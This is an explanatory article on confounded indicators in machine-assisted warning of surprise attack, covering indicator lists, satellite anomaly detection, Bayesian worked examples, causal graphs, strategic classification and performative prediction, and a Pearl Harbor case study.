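# Confounded indicators in machine-assisted warning of surprise attack

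## How indicators are used to warn of attack

Warning of surprise attack is the branch of intelligence work that tries to detect, in time for a defender to act, that another state or armed group is about to strike. An attack of any size takes preparation, such as recalling soldiers from leave, moving fuel and ammunition forward, opening new radio links at headquarters and stocking field hospitals with blood. Outsiders can see or hear some of this. An *indicator* is an observable activity that analysts take as a sign of attack preparation. A *warning system* consists of the people, indicator lists and software that turn such observations into a judgement that an attack may be coming.

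Armies also do nearly all of these things with no attack in mind. They hold exercises, rotate units and restock depots, and from outside this *routine activity* can look much like the opening of a war. Analysts have long had trouble telling the two apart. Software now has the same problem, because it does part of the watching and learns what to expect from past records, which seldom include the reason a column of lorries was on the road.

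### Indicator lists

During the Cold War, American analysts wrote down in advance what they expected an enemy's preparations for attack to look like. The standard account of their method comes from Cynthia Grabo, who worked on warning for the US government through much of that period and wrote a classified handbook on the subject in the early 1970s. A shortened public version, *Anticipating Surprise*, appeared in 2002.

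Grabo distinguished indicators from indications, which later writers often conflate. In Grabo's usage, an indicator is a step that the adversary should or might take in preparing for hostilities, and an *indication* is evidence that the adversary is actually taking it. Analysts compile a list of indicators in quiet times and then compare incoming reports with it. Today "indicator" commonly means the observable activity itself.

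Analysts drew the entries on an indicator list from three sources. The first was logic and long precedent, which show that no army fights for long without moving ammunition towards the front. The second was the particular adversary's doctrine, since a force that trains to cross rivers in a set order will bring up its bridging units in that order. The third was what the same state had done in its most recent war or crisis. The finished list covered civil defence, diplomacy, propaganda and the economy as well as troops.

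Grabo weighed the indicators on such a list rather than counting them. An indicator carries more weight when it has fewer innocent explanations. Heavier radio traffic has many possible causes, but taking thousands of lorries and their drivers out of the civilian economy at harvest time has far fewer, because it costs so much that a government will seldom do it for practice. Grabo then used the indicators as part of a wider judgement about intentions, asking whether the leaders care enough about the objective to fight for it, whether force could achieve it, whether the necessary forces are in place or on their way, whether other options have run out, and whether the risk looks bearable. Two or three of these questions concern things that no sensor can photograph, so an analyst with a completed list still had to argue for a conclusion.

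The Soviet Union also kept lists of indicators, and in Operation RYAN the KGB used a computer to search for signs of a Western nuclear attack.

Indicator lists are limited because they rest on experience. In *Strategic Warning*, a paper for the CIA's Sherman Kent Center, Davis (2003) attributes many failed estimates to analysts' sense of how things usually work in their subject, which leaves out the exceptional case. Davis's example is the American estimate of September 1962, in which analysts judged that the Soviet Union would not put nuclear weapons in Cuba. They did not know how badly informed Nikita Khrushchev was about the seriousness of American warnings.

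### Tactical and strategic warning

Writers on the subject distinguish tactical from strategic warning but disagree about where to draw the line. Davis defines tactical warning as warning of a specific incident, covering who will strike, where, when and by what means. Strategic warning, for Davis, concerns a change in the level or character of a danger, well before any sign of a particular incident, and is meant to help officials decide how much to prepare. Grabo drew the line much closer to the attack. In Grabo's definition, tactical warning is what a front-line commander or radar operator gets when the attacking force is already in motion, and operations staff are responsible for it. Everything earlier is strategic. Grabo would therefore class a build-up of tanks three weeks before an invasion as strategic warning, while Davis would class it as tactical once it helped analysts name the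 place and date.

For *The Warning Renaissance*, a monograph for the US National Intelligence University, Proctor (2024) coded the literature, consulted practitioners, and found little agreement on what the two terms meant. Proctor proposed replacing them with four functions: exploring the whole range of threats, tracking particular threats closely, supporting commanders as a crisis develops, and communicating the warning so that someone acts on it. The older terms remain in common use. Confounded indicators do most of their damage during tracking, in the weeks when forces are visibly gathering but have not yet attacked.

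Davis doubted that better tracking could ever eliminate surprise. Attackers learn from earlier attempts, and small deceptions or changes of method can be enough to surprise the defender. Davis compared the defender to a homeowner who cannot know when a burglar will come but can still buy good locks, lights and an alarm. The homeowner pays for these without ever being sure that a burglar was coming.

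### Signals and noise

The best-known terms for this difficulty, "signal" and "noise", come from Roberta Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation. Her *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) has one chapter on signals for Honolulu and another on noise there. A signal is evidence that pointed to the danger that in fact arrived, and noise is the competing evidence that pointed elsewhere or nowhere. Wohlstetter argued that the Americans had a good deal of relevant information in 1941 but could not pick it out before the attack, though it is easy to pick out in hindsight. RAND's *Roberta Wohlstetter* (2019) summarizes her explanation as a failure to see the signals amid the noise.

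Her distinction sorts pieces of evidence by what they turned out to mean. A confounded indicator poses a slightly different problem. The analyst may pick out the right item, such as a tank division leaving its barracks, and still be unable to tell from it whether the division is going to war or to a training ground. Clearing away irrelevant reports does not resolve this ambiguity.

### From satellite image to warning

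SINBAD (Smart Indicators and Warning Broad Area Detection) is an example of how warning work is now divided between machines and people. It is a pilot project of Allied Command Transformation, the NATO command that develops new military capabilities, and it buys satellite monitoring from the American company Planet Labs. According to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO's Two Strategic Commands Help Field SINBAD to Assess Commercial Monitoring* (2026), the project aims to find out whether commercial models and alerts are useful in practice, so it does not prove that dividing the work this way is effective.

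Someone first decides what to watch. Voutaz (2025), in *Machine Learning for Intelligence*, a report for the Swiss defence procurement office armasuisse, puts this direction by a decision maker first in the intelligence cycle. Satellites then take images of the chosen places. NATO Allied Command Transformation lists garrisons, ports, airfields and logistics sites as places to watch, and uses radar satellites as well as optical ones so that it can still collect images in bad weather. Software turns the images into quantities, such as the number of vehicles in a garrison's motor park each day. Voutaz warns that extracting such a series may lose information. In this example, the series keeps the number of vehicles but nothing that would indicate why they were there.

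The *baseline* is the level or pattern of activity that the system treats as normal. Suppose a garrison usually has between 200 and 240 vehicles in its park, but only about 60 every September, when the brigade goes away to train. A crude baseline would be just the average count, and a better one would include the September drop. In both cases, "normal" means only what the garrison has usually done before.

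The software then scores new observations against the baseline. An anomaly score measures how far they depart from the usual pattern. Voutaz describes the goal of anomaly detection as spotting abnormal and rare states in a mass of data, and a system can do that without records of past attacks. A risk score estimates how likely an attack is. Learning to do this from data requires records of past attacks or of something that stands in for them. People easily mistake an anomaly score for a risk score. A high anomaly score for an empty motor park in March shows only that this is unusual, not that an attack is likely.

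The system sends an alert when the score crosses a threshold. Lowering the threshold produces more *false alarms* (warnings with no attack behind them) and fewer *missed attacks* (attacks with no warning before them). Watching a wider area can catch preparations at a site that nobody had thought to list, but it also takes in many more sites where something unusual but harmless is happening. In Via Satellite's *Planet Wins New NATO Intelligence Deal* (2025), Planet describes its service as a move from surveillance of known targets to anomaly detection over broad areas.

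When a prospective bidder for the NATO contract asked how small an object the system had to make out, NATO Allied Command Transformation (2025) replied that it wanted only initial indications and warnings and change detection. Analysts then have to explain the change. They can check the images, compare them with other intelligence and consider other explanations. They must also decide when to give a warning. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, which revisits the case of Pearl Harbor, describes an analyst who has seen some signals in a fast-moving situation and must either alert the decision maker now or wait to learn more. The analyst starts with an estimate of each scenario's probability and revises it as signals arrive, and those signals may be independent or correlated. Correlation is easy to overlook when alerts come from a machine. If one large exercise empties five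 garrisons, the system may send five alerts, and an analyst who treats them as separate pieces of evidence will count the same event five times.

Officials may not act on a correct warning. Davis attributes this to other demands on their attention, the memory of earlier false alarms, and the cost of defensive measures that may prove unnecessary. Each false alarm therefore wastes effort and also makes the next warning harder to believe.

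### What the records hold

NATO Allied Command Transformation says SINBAD's archive holds more than nine years of data from across the globe. That is a long record for satellite monitoring but a very short one for learning what precedes an invasion. Over such a period, Russian forces held a major exercise nearly every year, along with many smaller ones, and launched one full-scale invasion of a neighbour, in Ukraine in February 2022. The archive therefore provides detailed data on garrisons, rotations and training seasons but almost no examples of the attacks the software is meant to warn about, and those few come from particular armies in particular places.

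The *base rate* is how often attacks occur in the periods under watch, before anyone considers an indicator. In warning it is very low, and this alone keeps false alarms common. Suppose a system watches a border for twenty years, about a thousand weeks, and one attack occurs. If the system raises a mistaken alert in only one quiet week out of fifty, it will still produce around twenty false alarms.

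The records also do not always show the outcome the attacker intended. Davis writes of "aborted positives", warnings of a real plan that the adversary then dropped, and counts as a success the American effort in the early 1990s to defuse war preparations between India and Pakistan. In a table of indicators and outcomes, such cases appear as preparations followed by no war, just as an ordinary exercise would. Software that takes "no attack followed" to mean "no attack was in preparation" will learn to treat successful warnings as false alarms.

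All of this is *observational data*, meaning records of what happened without an experiment to control the causes. Researchers testing a drug can give it to randomly chosen patients and compare them with the rest, but nobody can order a foreign army to mass on a border in randomly chosen years to see how often war follows. Armies mass for reasons that may also affect whether there is a war.

### Three meanings of "confounded"

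People call an indicator confounded in three different situations, and the remedy for one can be useless or even harmful in another. To illustrate them, suppose Davis's homeowner notices an unfamiliar van outside a neighbour's house and wonders about burglary.

The van and the burglary may share a common cause. In August many families are away. Builders like to work in empty houses, so more strange vans park in the street, and burglars like empty houses too. A resident who kept a diary would find that vans and burglaries increase together, although the builders have nothing to do with the thefts. Statisticians call the holiday season a *confounder*, a common cause that makes two things occur together even if neither causes the other. The diary would be somewhat useful for forecasting burglaries in August, but it would mislead a resident who saw a van in February.

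In military warning the usual confounder is a political crisis. A government in a crisis moves tanks to the border as a precaution or a threat, and the same crisis makes a decision to attack more likely. Tanks at the border will therefore be correlated with war in past records, even if many of them were sent there to deter one. To find out how much tank movements indicate beyond the crisis itself, an analyst has to compare crises in which tanks moved with crises in which they did not. An analyst who compares tense years with calm ones will attribute the effect of the crisis to the tanks.

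An *alternative cause* is simpler. The van belongs to a plumber, and the tanks are at the border for the brigade's autumn exercise. The exercise may have nothing to do with any plan to attack, but it looks the same. Outside information helps a great deal here. A telephone call to the neighbour will establish why the van is there, and an exercise calendar gives some evidence of why the tanks are.

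Attackers also use *deliberate imitation*, as when a burglar paints a plumber's name on the van. An army planning an attack announces a *cover exercise*, or actually holds one, so that its preparations look routine. Outside information helps when the alternative cause is innocent, but here it can do harm because the attacker has supplied it. Even proof that the exercise is genuine doesn't rule out an attack, since troops can train for a fortnight and then cross the border from where they are.

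Only a common cause is confounding in the strict statistical sense. Intelligence writing uses the word more loosely, and a *confounded indicator* is one whose link to attack preparation is mixed with the effects of confounders or alternative causes, so that analysts cannot separate them using the indicator alone. Probability and causal graphs, which are diagrams of what causes what, make the differences exact. Imitation differs somewhat from the other cases because the attacker chooses it with the defender's expectations in mind. An attacker might imitate a routine activity because the defender has stopped worrying about it, whereas the activity's innocent causes do not depend on whether the defender is worried.

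## What probability and causal graphs show

A minimal causal graph for warning has two arrows, one from attack preparation to a build-up of forces near a border and one from exercises to the same build-up. Satellites can photograph the build-up but neither of its causes, so an analyst has to infer the cause from the effect.

Political tension, the usual confounder in military warning, is a fourth variable. It may have arrows to preparation, exercises and the build-up itself. An alternative cause only adds a second arrow into the indicator.

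Leaving out the arrow between exercises and preparation in a causal graph implies that the army schedules its exercises without regard to any plan of attack. That is false for a cover exercise, which is held because of the plan, so the graph then needs an arrow from preparation to exercises. Some arithmetic shows how much this arrow matters.

### Bayes' rule and a worked example

Bayes' rule tells an analyst how far an observation should change an estimate. The CIA began testing it on warning problems in 1967, and Zlotnick's *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis* gives the researchers' formula as R = P × L. P is the odds of war before the new evidence, R is the odds after it, and L is the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if an attack is in preparation than if it is not. If foreign troops move to a border, and the analyst thinks the move twice as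 likely before a war as otherwise, L is 2 and the odds double. Analysts in the CIA trials chose the starting odds and then supplied only the likelihood ratios, and the computer did the multiplication.

The following numbers are invented. In any month, the chance that a neighbouring state is preparing an attack is 0.2%, and the chance that it is holding a large exercise is 15%. Neither makes the other more likely. Preparation alone produces a visible build-up with probability 0.9, an exercise alone with probability 0.8, and everything else (a flood, a parade, a misread image) with probability 0.01.

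If these causes act independently, a build-up is absent only when every cause present fails to produce it. When preparation and an exercise are both under way, the probability of that is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.99 = 0.0198, so the probability of a build-up is 0.9802. The same calculation gives 0.901 for preparation without an exercise, 0.802 for an exercise without preparation, and 0.01 for neither.

An analyst who sees a build-up but doesn't know whether an exercise is under way has to average over both possibilities. A build-up appears in about 91% of months with attack preparation and 12.9% of months without it, so the likelihood ratio is about 7. The starting odds of attack preparation are 1 to 499. Multiplying by 7 gives 7 to 499, a probability of about 1.4%.

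Counting months gives the same answer. In 100,000 months, the neighbour prepares an attack in 200. A build-up appears in 183 of those months and in about 12,850 of the others. The indicator therefore detects about nine in ten preparations, but about 70 of every 71 build-ups are harmless.

### Explaining away

Suppose the analyst learns that an exercise is under way. The build-up then has probability 0.9802 if an attack is being prepared and 0.802 if not, so the likelihood ratio falls to 1.2 and the chance of attack preparation to 0.24%, barely higher than before the build-up was seen. If the analyst learns instead that there is no exercise, the ratio is 0.901 to 0.01, or about 90, and the chance rises to 15%. The satellite image is the same in both cases, but the estimates differ by a factor of about sixty depending on whether there is an exercise.

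*Explaining away* occurs when learning of one cause of an observation makes another cause less probable. People readily reason this way in everyday life. In *Qualitative propagation and scenario-based approaches to explanation of probabilistic reasoning* (written about 1990), Henrion and Druzdzel (2013) told volunteers about Harry, who starts sneezing in a stranger's house and may have either a cold or a cat allergy. Most volunteers said that small paw prints on the furniture should make Harry doubt that he had a cold. When a small dog then barked next door, they said a cold became more likely again, because the dog accounted for the prints.

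The paper also gives the exact condition for explaining away. It occurs when the probability of the observation with both causes present, multiplied by its probability with neither, is less than the product of its probabilities with each cause alone. In the worked example the products are about 0.01 and 0.72, so the condition holds easily. If the first product is larger, the effect reverses. Henrion and Druzdzel's example is smoke from a fire that needs both fuel and a spark. Someone who sees smoke and finds fuel should think a spark more likely. A military equivalent would be a build-up so large that an army could reach it only by adding war preparations to an exercise. News of the exercise would then make war preparations more likely.

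Explaining away also depends on seeing the indicator. Agosta (2013) proved in *"Conditional Inter-Causally Independent" node distributions, a property of "noisy-or" models* that, for independent causes of this kind, learning about one reveals nothing about the other when the indicator is known to be absent. In the worked example, a month without a build-up cuts the odds of attack preparation tenfold whether or not an exercise is on.

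The 15% is the least certain of these figures because it depends on the 1% allowed for all other causes. Henrion and Druzdzel call this the *leak probability*, the chance that the effect appears without any of the causes in the model. If it were 5%, the chance of attack preparation given a build-up outside any exercise would fall from 15% to 3.5%. The leak also includes unannounced exercises, so an analyst with a poor exercise calendar should use the higher value.

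### When the exercise is the cover

Henrion and Druzdzel's theorem requires that the two causes be connected only through their common effect. A cover exercise violates this requirement. Suppose attackers use exercises as cover for preparing 90% of their attacks, while exercises occur in 15% of other months. An exercise is then six times as common in months of attack preparation as in other months, and this factor of six multiplies the odds that an attack is being prepared.

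| What the analyst knows | Exercises unrelated to attack plans | 90% of attacks prepared under an exercise |
|---|---|---|
| A build-up | 1.4% | 1.5% |
| A build-up during an exercise | 0.24% | 1.4% |
| A build-up with no exercise | 15% | 2.1% |

The chance of attack during an exercise is now about 1.4%, six times what the independence assumption gives. Learning of the exercise leaves the analyst's estimate almost exactly what it was after the build-up. The lower estimate in the middle column came entirely from the missing arrow, and the analyst could not detect that mistake from the satellite images or the exercise calendar.

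It is also hard to find out which column applies. Estimating the share of attacks that begin during exercises requires many attacks by the same adversary, and there may be one or none. If the share were 50%, the chance of attack during an exercise would be 0.8%, more than three times the reassuring figure.

### Lemmer's model of airfield activity

Computer scientists were building graphs of this kind for military warning by the early 1990s. *Causal Modeling*, a 1993 paper (Lemmer 2013), describes part of a system meant to infer an enemy's intentions regarding air power from an abnormally high number of takeoffs and landings at an airfield. The enemy might be flying in supplies, which Lemmer calls logistics movement, dispersing fighter units to the base, or doing both. Which of these is happening matters a great deal for judging what the enemy plans to do next.

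Lemmer treats the two as independent causes of the abnormal count and combines them with the rule from the worked example. If each cause i that is present has probability pᵢ of producing the effect, then

probability of the effect = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…

Each pᵢ is the probability that the cause *produces* the effect. It is lower than the probability of seeing the effect when the cause is present, since something else may produce the effect at the same time. For attack preparation in the worked example, the two probabilities are 0.9 and about 0.91. The gap widens as the other causes become more common, so an expert who takes pᵢ directly from past records will credit preparation with build-ups that exercises produced.

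The rule is only a default. Lemmer adds a term for causes that reinforce or hinder each other, which would fit the case of an army with too few transporters to hold an exercise and prepare an attack, both at full scale, at the same time. Another term covers conditions necessary for the effect.

The model also separates an event from the report of it. Jamming can disable a sensor or produce false reports, and the sensor's condition affects how often it misses things, so the report has causes besides the aircraft. Zlotnick noticed a similar problem among human analysts in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Those who thought the Soviet Union would never be foolish enough to ship missiles to Cuba were therefore slower to believe refugees who reported seeing them.

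Lemmer's graphs differ from the usual ones mainly in how they treat effects that share a cause. A supply airlift raises both the number of landings and the radio traffic on the logistics network, and a commander running a deception may suppress one or both. Ordinary graphs of the time would treat the two signs as independent given the airlift, which Lemmer thought unreasonable. Multiplying their likelihood ratios as if they were independent overstates the evidence, much like counting one exercise five times because it emptied five garrisons.

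Lemmer reports that the method made models easier to build and maintain, and says that empirical validation would be valuable. The paper contains no test against real warning problems. Lemmer supports the method with an argument about how experts think, and the numbers in such a model still come from the experts.

### When confounding does no harm

A forecaster can often ignore confounding. Suppose software has no data on exercises and only counts, over a very long record, how often attack preparation accompanied a build-up. It would put the probability of attack preparation at 1.4%, which is correct for anyone who knows only that there is a build-up. As long as exercises, tension and attacks keep occurring in the same proportions, its forecasts will be right on average.

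Confounded indicators can still improve predictions. *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (Góis, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bank predicting which applicants will repay a loan. Income may affect repayment directly. Education may have no effect of its own but still predict repayment, because family background influences both education and repayment, so a bank that ignores education loses useful information.

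An analyst who already knows about the confounder can mistakenly count it again. Suppose, ignoring exercises, that one month in ten is politically tense. The neighbour is preparing an attack in 1.1% of tense months and 0.1% of calm ones, which again averages 0.2%. In tense months a build-up appears 95% of the time if an attack is in preparation and 50% of the time if not. In calm months the figures are 90% and 2%. The likelihood ratio of a build-up is about 14 over all months but 1.9 within tense months, so an analyst who has already raised the probability of attack because of the tension would count the tension twice by using 14.

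An analyst who has already raised the estimate to 1.1% because of the crisis, and then multiplies the odds by 14, will get 13% when the right answer is 2.1%. Zlotnick described the same effect in words. When a big power threatens a small neighbour, the warnings, propaganda and alerts soon rule out the possibility that nothing is going on. The remaining alternative to invasion is heavy pressure, which also brings troops to the border, so the likelihood ratio drops to about 1 when officials most want an answer.

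### When the world changes

A *distribution shift* is a change between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on. The software in the earlier example learned a 1.4% probability of attack given a build-up, when exercises took place in 15% of months. If the neighbour starts holding exercises in half of all months, the true probability falls to about 0.5%, and the software overstates the danger about threefold. If the neighbour cuts exercises to 1% of months, perhaps to save fuel, the true probability rises to 9%. The software still reports 1.4%, so a warning threshold set under the old conditions may miss an attack. Experimenters call this reliance on a pattern that merely held in the training data a shortcut.

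The causal graph makes the correction easier because only the frequency of exercises has changed. The probability of a build-up is still 0.9 from preparation, 0.8 from an exercise and 0.01 from everything else. An analyst with the graph can update the frequency of exercises and recalculate, but one with only the 1.4% figure must wait for new records.

Evidence can become outdated even when the proportions stay the same. In the summer of 1962 Soviet leaders said publicly that their military aid to Cuba was purely defensive. Zlotnick argues that even an honest assurance describes a government's policy only on the day it is given, and the policy may change. A system that stores such a statement with a fixed likelihood ratio will keep counting it after the policy has changed.

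### An adversary who adapts

An adversary who wants to escape notice may change the data on purpose. *Strategic classification* is the theory of how people alter what a classifier measures to get a better result from it, and it is usually applied to job applicants and borrowers. In *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019), a decision maker scores a person's features x with a rule f. The person can change the features by an action a, at a cost c(a; x), and chooses the action that maximizes f(x + a) − c(a; x). For a state planning an attack, f would score how harmless the state looks to the defender, and the cost would be the money, time or readiness it gives up to look that way.

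Miller and colleagues distinguish *improvement*, in which the person's response changes what the decision maker cares about, from *gaming*, in which only the score changes. Suppose a software company favours applicants who contribute to open-source projects. If contributing makes people better engineers, the causal arrow runs from contributions to skill, and applicants who respond to the rule will improve. If skilled engineers just contribute more, the arrow runs the other way, and the extra contributions change only the score. The company's past records could look the same in both cases.

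Many entries on an indicator list are effects of a decision to attack, as open-source work is an effect of skill in the second case. An army can show fewer indicators by keeping its radios quiet, without changing its plan. Other entries are also steps the attack needs, such as moving ammunition forward. This step follows from the decision but also helps the attack succeed, so an attacker who skips it to avoid notice weakens the attack. Grabo's advice to give more weight to indicators that take more resources to produce therefore has a causal justification.

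How hard an indicator is to change matters separately from the direction of the causal arrows. Miller and colleagues construct a case in which a rule that looks only at an effect still produces improvement, because changing the effect together with its cause is easier than faking the effect alone. Similarly, radio traffic does not cause wars, but it remains a useful sign if the easiest way to keep a headquarters quiet is not to assemble it.

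Suppose a designer could always find a rule that induces improvement when one exists, and report failure when none does. The central theorem of Miller and colleagues shows that this designer could also work out the direction of every arrow in a causal graph, given only which variables are linked. The proof takes one link at a time, treats one end as the outcome and lets people change only the other end. If some rule brings improvement, the arrow must run towards the outcome, and if none does, it runs the other way. Past records cannot in general settle the direction of arrows, so they are not enough on their own to design the rule. Miller and colleagues add that the task is still possible, but it is a causal inference problem with the usual difficulties.

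Góis and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a lending rule that uses only the causes of repayment makes no errors once applicants have adapted, provided they are willing to spend enough on adapting. This works because an applicant who raises their income to get the loan really does become able to repay it. Nothing comparable happens when an army tries to look peaceful while still planning to attack. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) set out to relax the older assumption that changing the features leaves the true outcome alone, but that assumption is right for an army hiding its preparations. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) reports that in early work under this assumption, a rule built to withstand gaming did better than a standard one, but its accuracy still fell as gaming increased.

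Góis and colleagues also allow for applicants who will go to greater lengths than anyone in the historical data. A government that has decided on war is an extreme example. It may make sacrifices that it has never made for an exercise, so records of its peacetime behaviour will understate what it would do to avoid notice.

A causal graph can solve this problem only if it includes the adversary. Ramiah, Smith and colleagues (2024) point out in *Bayesian Graphs of Intelligent Causation* that standard causal methods assume the people subject to an intervention will not react intelligently to frustrate it. The team, which includes researchers from the British defence laboratory Dstl, adds the adversary's goals, capabilities and knowledge to the graph so that the defender can estimate how the adversary would respond to each defensive measure. Their example is an enemy trying to infiltrate an agent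 into a friendly state. The method requires the defender to assign reasonable probabilities to what the adversary wants and knows, which a surprised defender has usually misjudged.

### Warnings that change the record

Warning is meant to lead to action, which can affect whether the attack happens, so a causal graph needs an arrow from the warning to the attack. Zlotnick discussed a similar problem with President Kennedy's public statements in 1962 that the United States would take a grave view of strategic missiles in Cuba. An analyst applying Bayes' rule mechanically would say that such statements are more probable if missiles are on their way, and so would raise the odds that they are. But Kennedy was presumably hoping to dissuade the Soviet leaders, and dissuading them would lower the odds. For evidence of this sort, Zlotnick advised analysts to judge directly how it changed the odds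 instead of estimating likelihood ratios.

Suppose the defender in the worked example mobilises at every build-up, and mobilisation makes the neighbour call off seven planned attacks in ten. In 100,000 months there are 183 preparations with a visible build-up and 17 without one, but the record will contain only about 55 attacks after a build-up, along with the 17 without one. An attack will follow 0.4% of build-ups, although one was being prepared in 1.4% of them. Software trained on this record will give the indicator less weight because the defender acted on it. If mobilisation always worked, every attack in the record would come without a build-up, and the software would treat massed troops as a sign of peace. Historians still disagree about whether Israel's alert of May 1973 deterred an attack or whether no attack was coming.

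Machine-learning researchers call this *performative prediction*. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes it as a distribution shift caused by using a model, which can make a prediction either wrong or self-fulfilling. Both are possible in a crisis, since a mobilisation may deter the other side or frighten it into striking first. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives a medical example in which doctors predict an illness in order to prevent it, and the patients they help then appear in the next model's data as people who did not fall ill.

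This worry predates machine learning. The economist Oskar Morgenstern thought that an influential forecast would necessarily change what it was forecasting and so invalidate itself. *Performative Prediction* (2023) recounts later scholars' reply that if the outcome changes smoothly with the forecast, some forecast will equal the outcome it causes. Suppose the chance of attack is 60% if nobody gives a warning, and falls by five percentage points for every ten points in the announced probability. A forecaster who announces 40% will bring the chance down to 40% and be right. One who announces 100% will bring it down to 10% and look badly wrong, although far fewer attacks will occur. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that accurate, self-consistent forecasts are always achievable but not always desirable. An organisation that grades its warning staff on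 accuracy alone will in effect reward the forecaster who announces 40% over the one who announces 100%.

Even without any mobilisation, the absence of an attack is a poor standard for judging forecasts. In August 1969 several American intelligence officers warned that the Soviet Union would probably attack China within a month. Fisk's *The Sino-Soviet Border Dispute* describes a CIA experiment on that problem. Six senior analysts from different offices put the chance of an attack during September at 20%, 20%, 25%, 35%, 40% and 85%. Each week they gave a new intuitive estimate, listed the events that had influenced them, such as the absence of any call-up of Soviet reserves, and judged how probable each event was with and without a coming attack. A computer then applied Bayes' rule. For five of the six analysts, the calculated figure stayed below the intuitive one. Since no attack came, Fisk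 judged that an official would have done better to follow the calculation.

That is weak evidence for the method. Any procedure that lowers estimates will look good in a month of peace, and Fisk partly acknowledges this, noting that the intuitive figures would have been more accurate had war come. If Soviet leaders had planned an attack and dropped it, the case would have been another of Davis's aborted positives. The signs also had another possible cause. According to CNA, an American research organisation, Moscow was combining offers of talks with increasingly provocative threats, some of them nuclear, to make China negotiate. The experiment was more clearly useful as a record of why the analysts disagreed. One had treated Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin's visit to Peking that September as irrelevant, and another as a strong sign that there would be no war.

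### What observational data cannot answer

Causal theorists sort questions into three levels, called seeing, doing and imagining, in a hierarchy named after the computer scientist Judea Pearl. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) develops his work. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) illustrates seeing with what a doctor can infer about a disease from a symptom, and doing with whether taking aspirin will cure a headache. Imagining concerns what would have happened if someone had acted differently.

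Warning involves questions at all three levels of the causal hierarchy. The first level, seeing, includes how often attacks have followed a build-up like this one. Records can answer that question, at least for the conditions in which they were collected. The second, doing, includes whether mobilising will prevent an attack. The third, imagining, includes whether the neighbour would have attacked last spring if the defender had not mobilised. Information from a lower level cannot in general answer questions at a higher one. Vonk (2026) reports this result as the causal hierarchy theorem in *From inference to influence*, a Leiden thesis on causal methods for security problems. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) adds that the gap between levels exists for almost all causal models.

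Suppose the archives cover 200 crises. The defender mobilised in 100 of them, and 10 of those ended in attack. It did not mobilise in the other 100, and 10 of those also ended in attack. Perhaps mobilisation has no effect, and any crisis has a one in ten chance of ending in attack. Or perhaps the defender mobilised in the more dangerous crises, 40 of which would otherwise have ended in attack, and prevented 30 of those attacks. Both explanations fit these counts, and both would still fit if the archives covered 2,000 crises in the same proportions.

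An analyst needs assumptions from outside the table to tell the stories apart. *Identification* means showing that a causal question can be answered from the available data under stated assumptions. Vonk sets out the usual ones. The analyst must have a measure of how dangerous each crisis was, and equally dangerous crises must differ only by chance in whether the defender mobilised. At each level of danger, there must also be some crises in which the defender mobilised and some in which it did not. Comparing equally dangerous crises then gives the effect of mobilising. A cautious defender violates the second assumption by always mobilising in the worst crises, which leaves no crises without mobilisation for the comparison that matters most.

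Adding more detail about each crisis makes the crises within each group more alike, but it also makes the groups smaller, and with few wars on record they soon become empty. The usual method also assumes that what happens in one case does not affect another. But adversaries learn from how a defender reacts, so a mobilisation that worked in the spring may change what an army tries in the autumn. Even a perfect average over similar crises would not show whether a particular alert deterred a particular attack. That depends on what the adversary's government would have decided without the alert, and the best evidence of this is usually in its own archives.

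## Attacks that were taken for routine activity

Inquiries and historians have uncovered enough about what defenders noticed and what attackers were doing to compare the attacks on Pearl Harbor in 1941, Israel in 1973 and 2023, and Ukraine in 2022. For each attack, it is useful to know which indicators people saw, how they explained them as routine, why that explanation seemed credible, and what might have shown it was wrong. The attacks on Pearl Harbor and Israel came as surprises. American and British intelligence correctly predicted the invasion of Ukraine, although Russia had described its build-up as exercises.

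### Pearl Harbor, 1941

On 26 November 1941 the American naval command in the Philippines reported that Japan's main aircraft carriers were probably still near their bases at Sasebo and Kure. From the next day American stations heard no radio traffic they could attribute to the carriers. On 1 December the Office of Naval Intelligence concluded that the ships were in home waters. They were in fact crossing the northern Pacific, and on 7 December their aircraft attacked the US Pacific Fleet at Pearl Harbor, Hawaii.

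Before the attack on Pearl Harbor, the indicator was an absence of radio traffic from the Japanese carriers. This had a good routine explanation, because ships in port have little need for long-range radio. Copple (2024), in *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, reports that Edward Layton, the Pacific Fleet's intelligence officer, assumed the carriers were at home because carriers at sea usually had a different radio pattern. Admiral Husband Kimmel, who commanded the fleet, later testified that radio analysis had already lost track of the carriers about a dozen times in the previous six months. The Japanese navy encouraged the mistake by changing its call signs and sending false traffic from shore stations.

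*Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, by David Blum and Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, tries to estimate how much an analyst could have learned from the silence. Its model divides the Pacific into large triangles and, every half-day from 27 November, updates the probability that the carriers are in each one. It starts by treating the carriers as certain to be in home waters, as American analysts believed. It also assigns probabilities to six possible targets, based loosely on American documents of the time. After the breakdown of talks between Japan and the United States, and a report that two Japanese task forces were forming, the model gives an 85.5% probability that the carriers' target is Manila Bay in the Philippines and a 9.5% probability that it is Oahu.

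Blum and Paté-Cornell then use the silence as evidence. They set the chance of hearing nothing from the carriers in any half-day at 0.8 if the carriers were in home waters or on the open ocean, 0.5 if they were near one of the six targets, and 0.2 if they were near China or the Japanese-held islands of the central Pacific, where Americans expected plenty of radio traffic. The likelihood ratio between home waters and the open ocean is therefore 1, so no amount of silence could show whether the carriers were at Kure or halfway to Hawaii.

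As the silence continued, the chance of an imminent attack on Manila fell and the chance of one on Oahu slowly rose. A force sailing straight to Manila would have arrived within a few days. Each silent half-day is also 1.6 times as probable for a force in the open ocean as for one near the Philippines, so six in a row are about 17 times as probable. Even so, on 6 December the model's estimate of the chance of an attack on Oahu within a week was only 2.5%.

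The model nevertheless produces an alert for Oahu on 2 December, when the chance of an attack there within two days was too small to show on the paper's graph. It does so because Blum and Paté-Cornell set the loss from a strike on Oahu without warning at 1 and the loss from an alert at 0.00001. Leaving aside a small discount for delay, an alert is then worth giving if it has more than a one in 100,000 chance of averting the loss from a strike.

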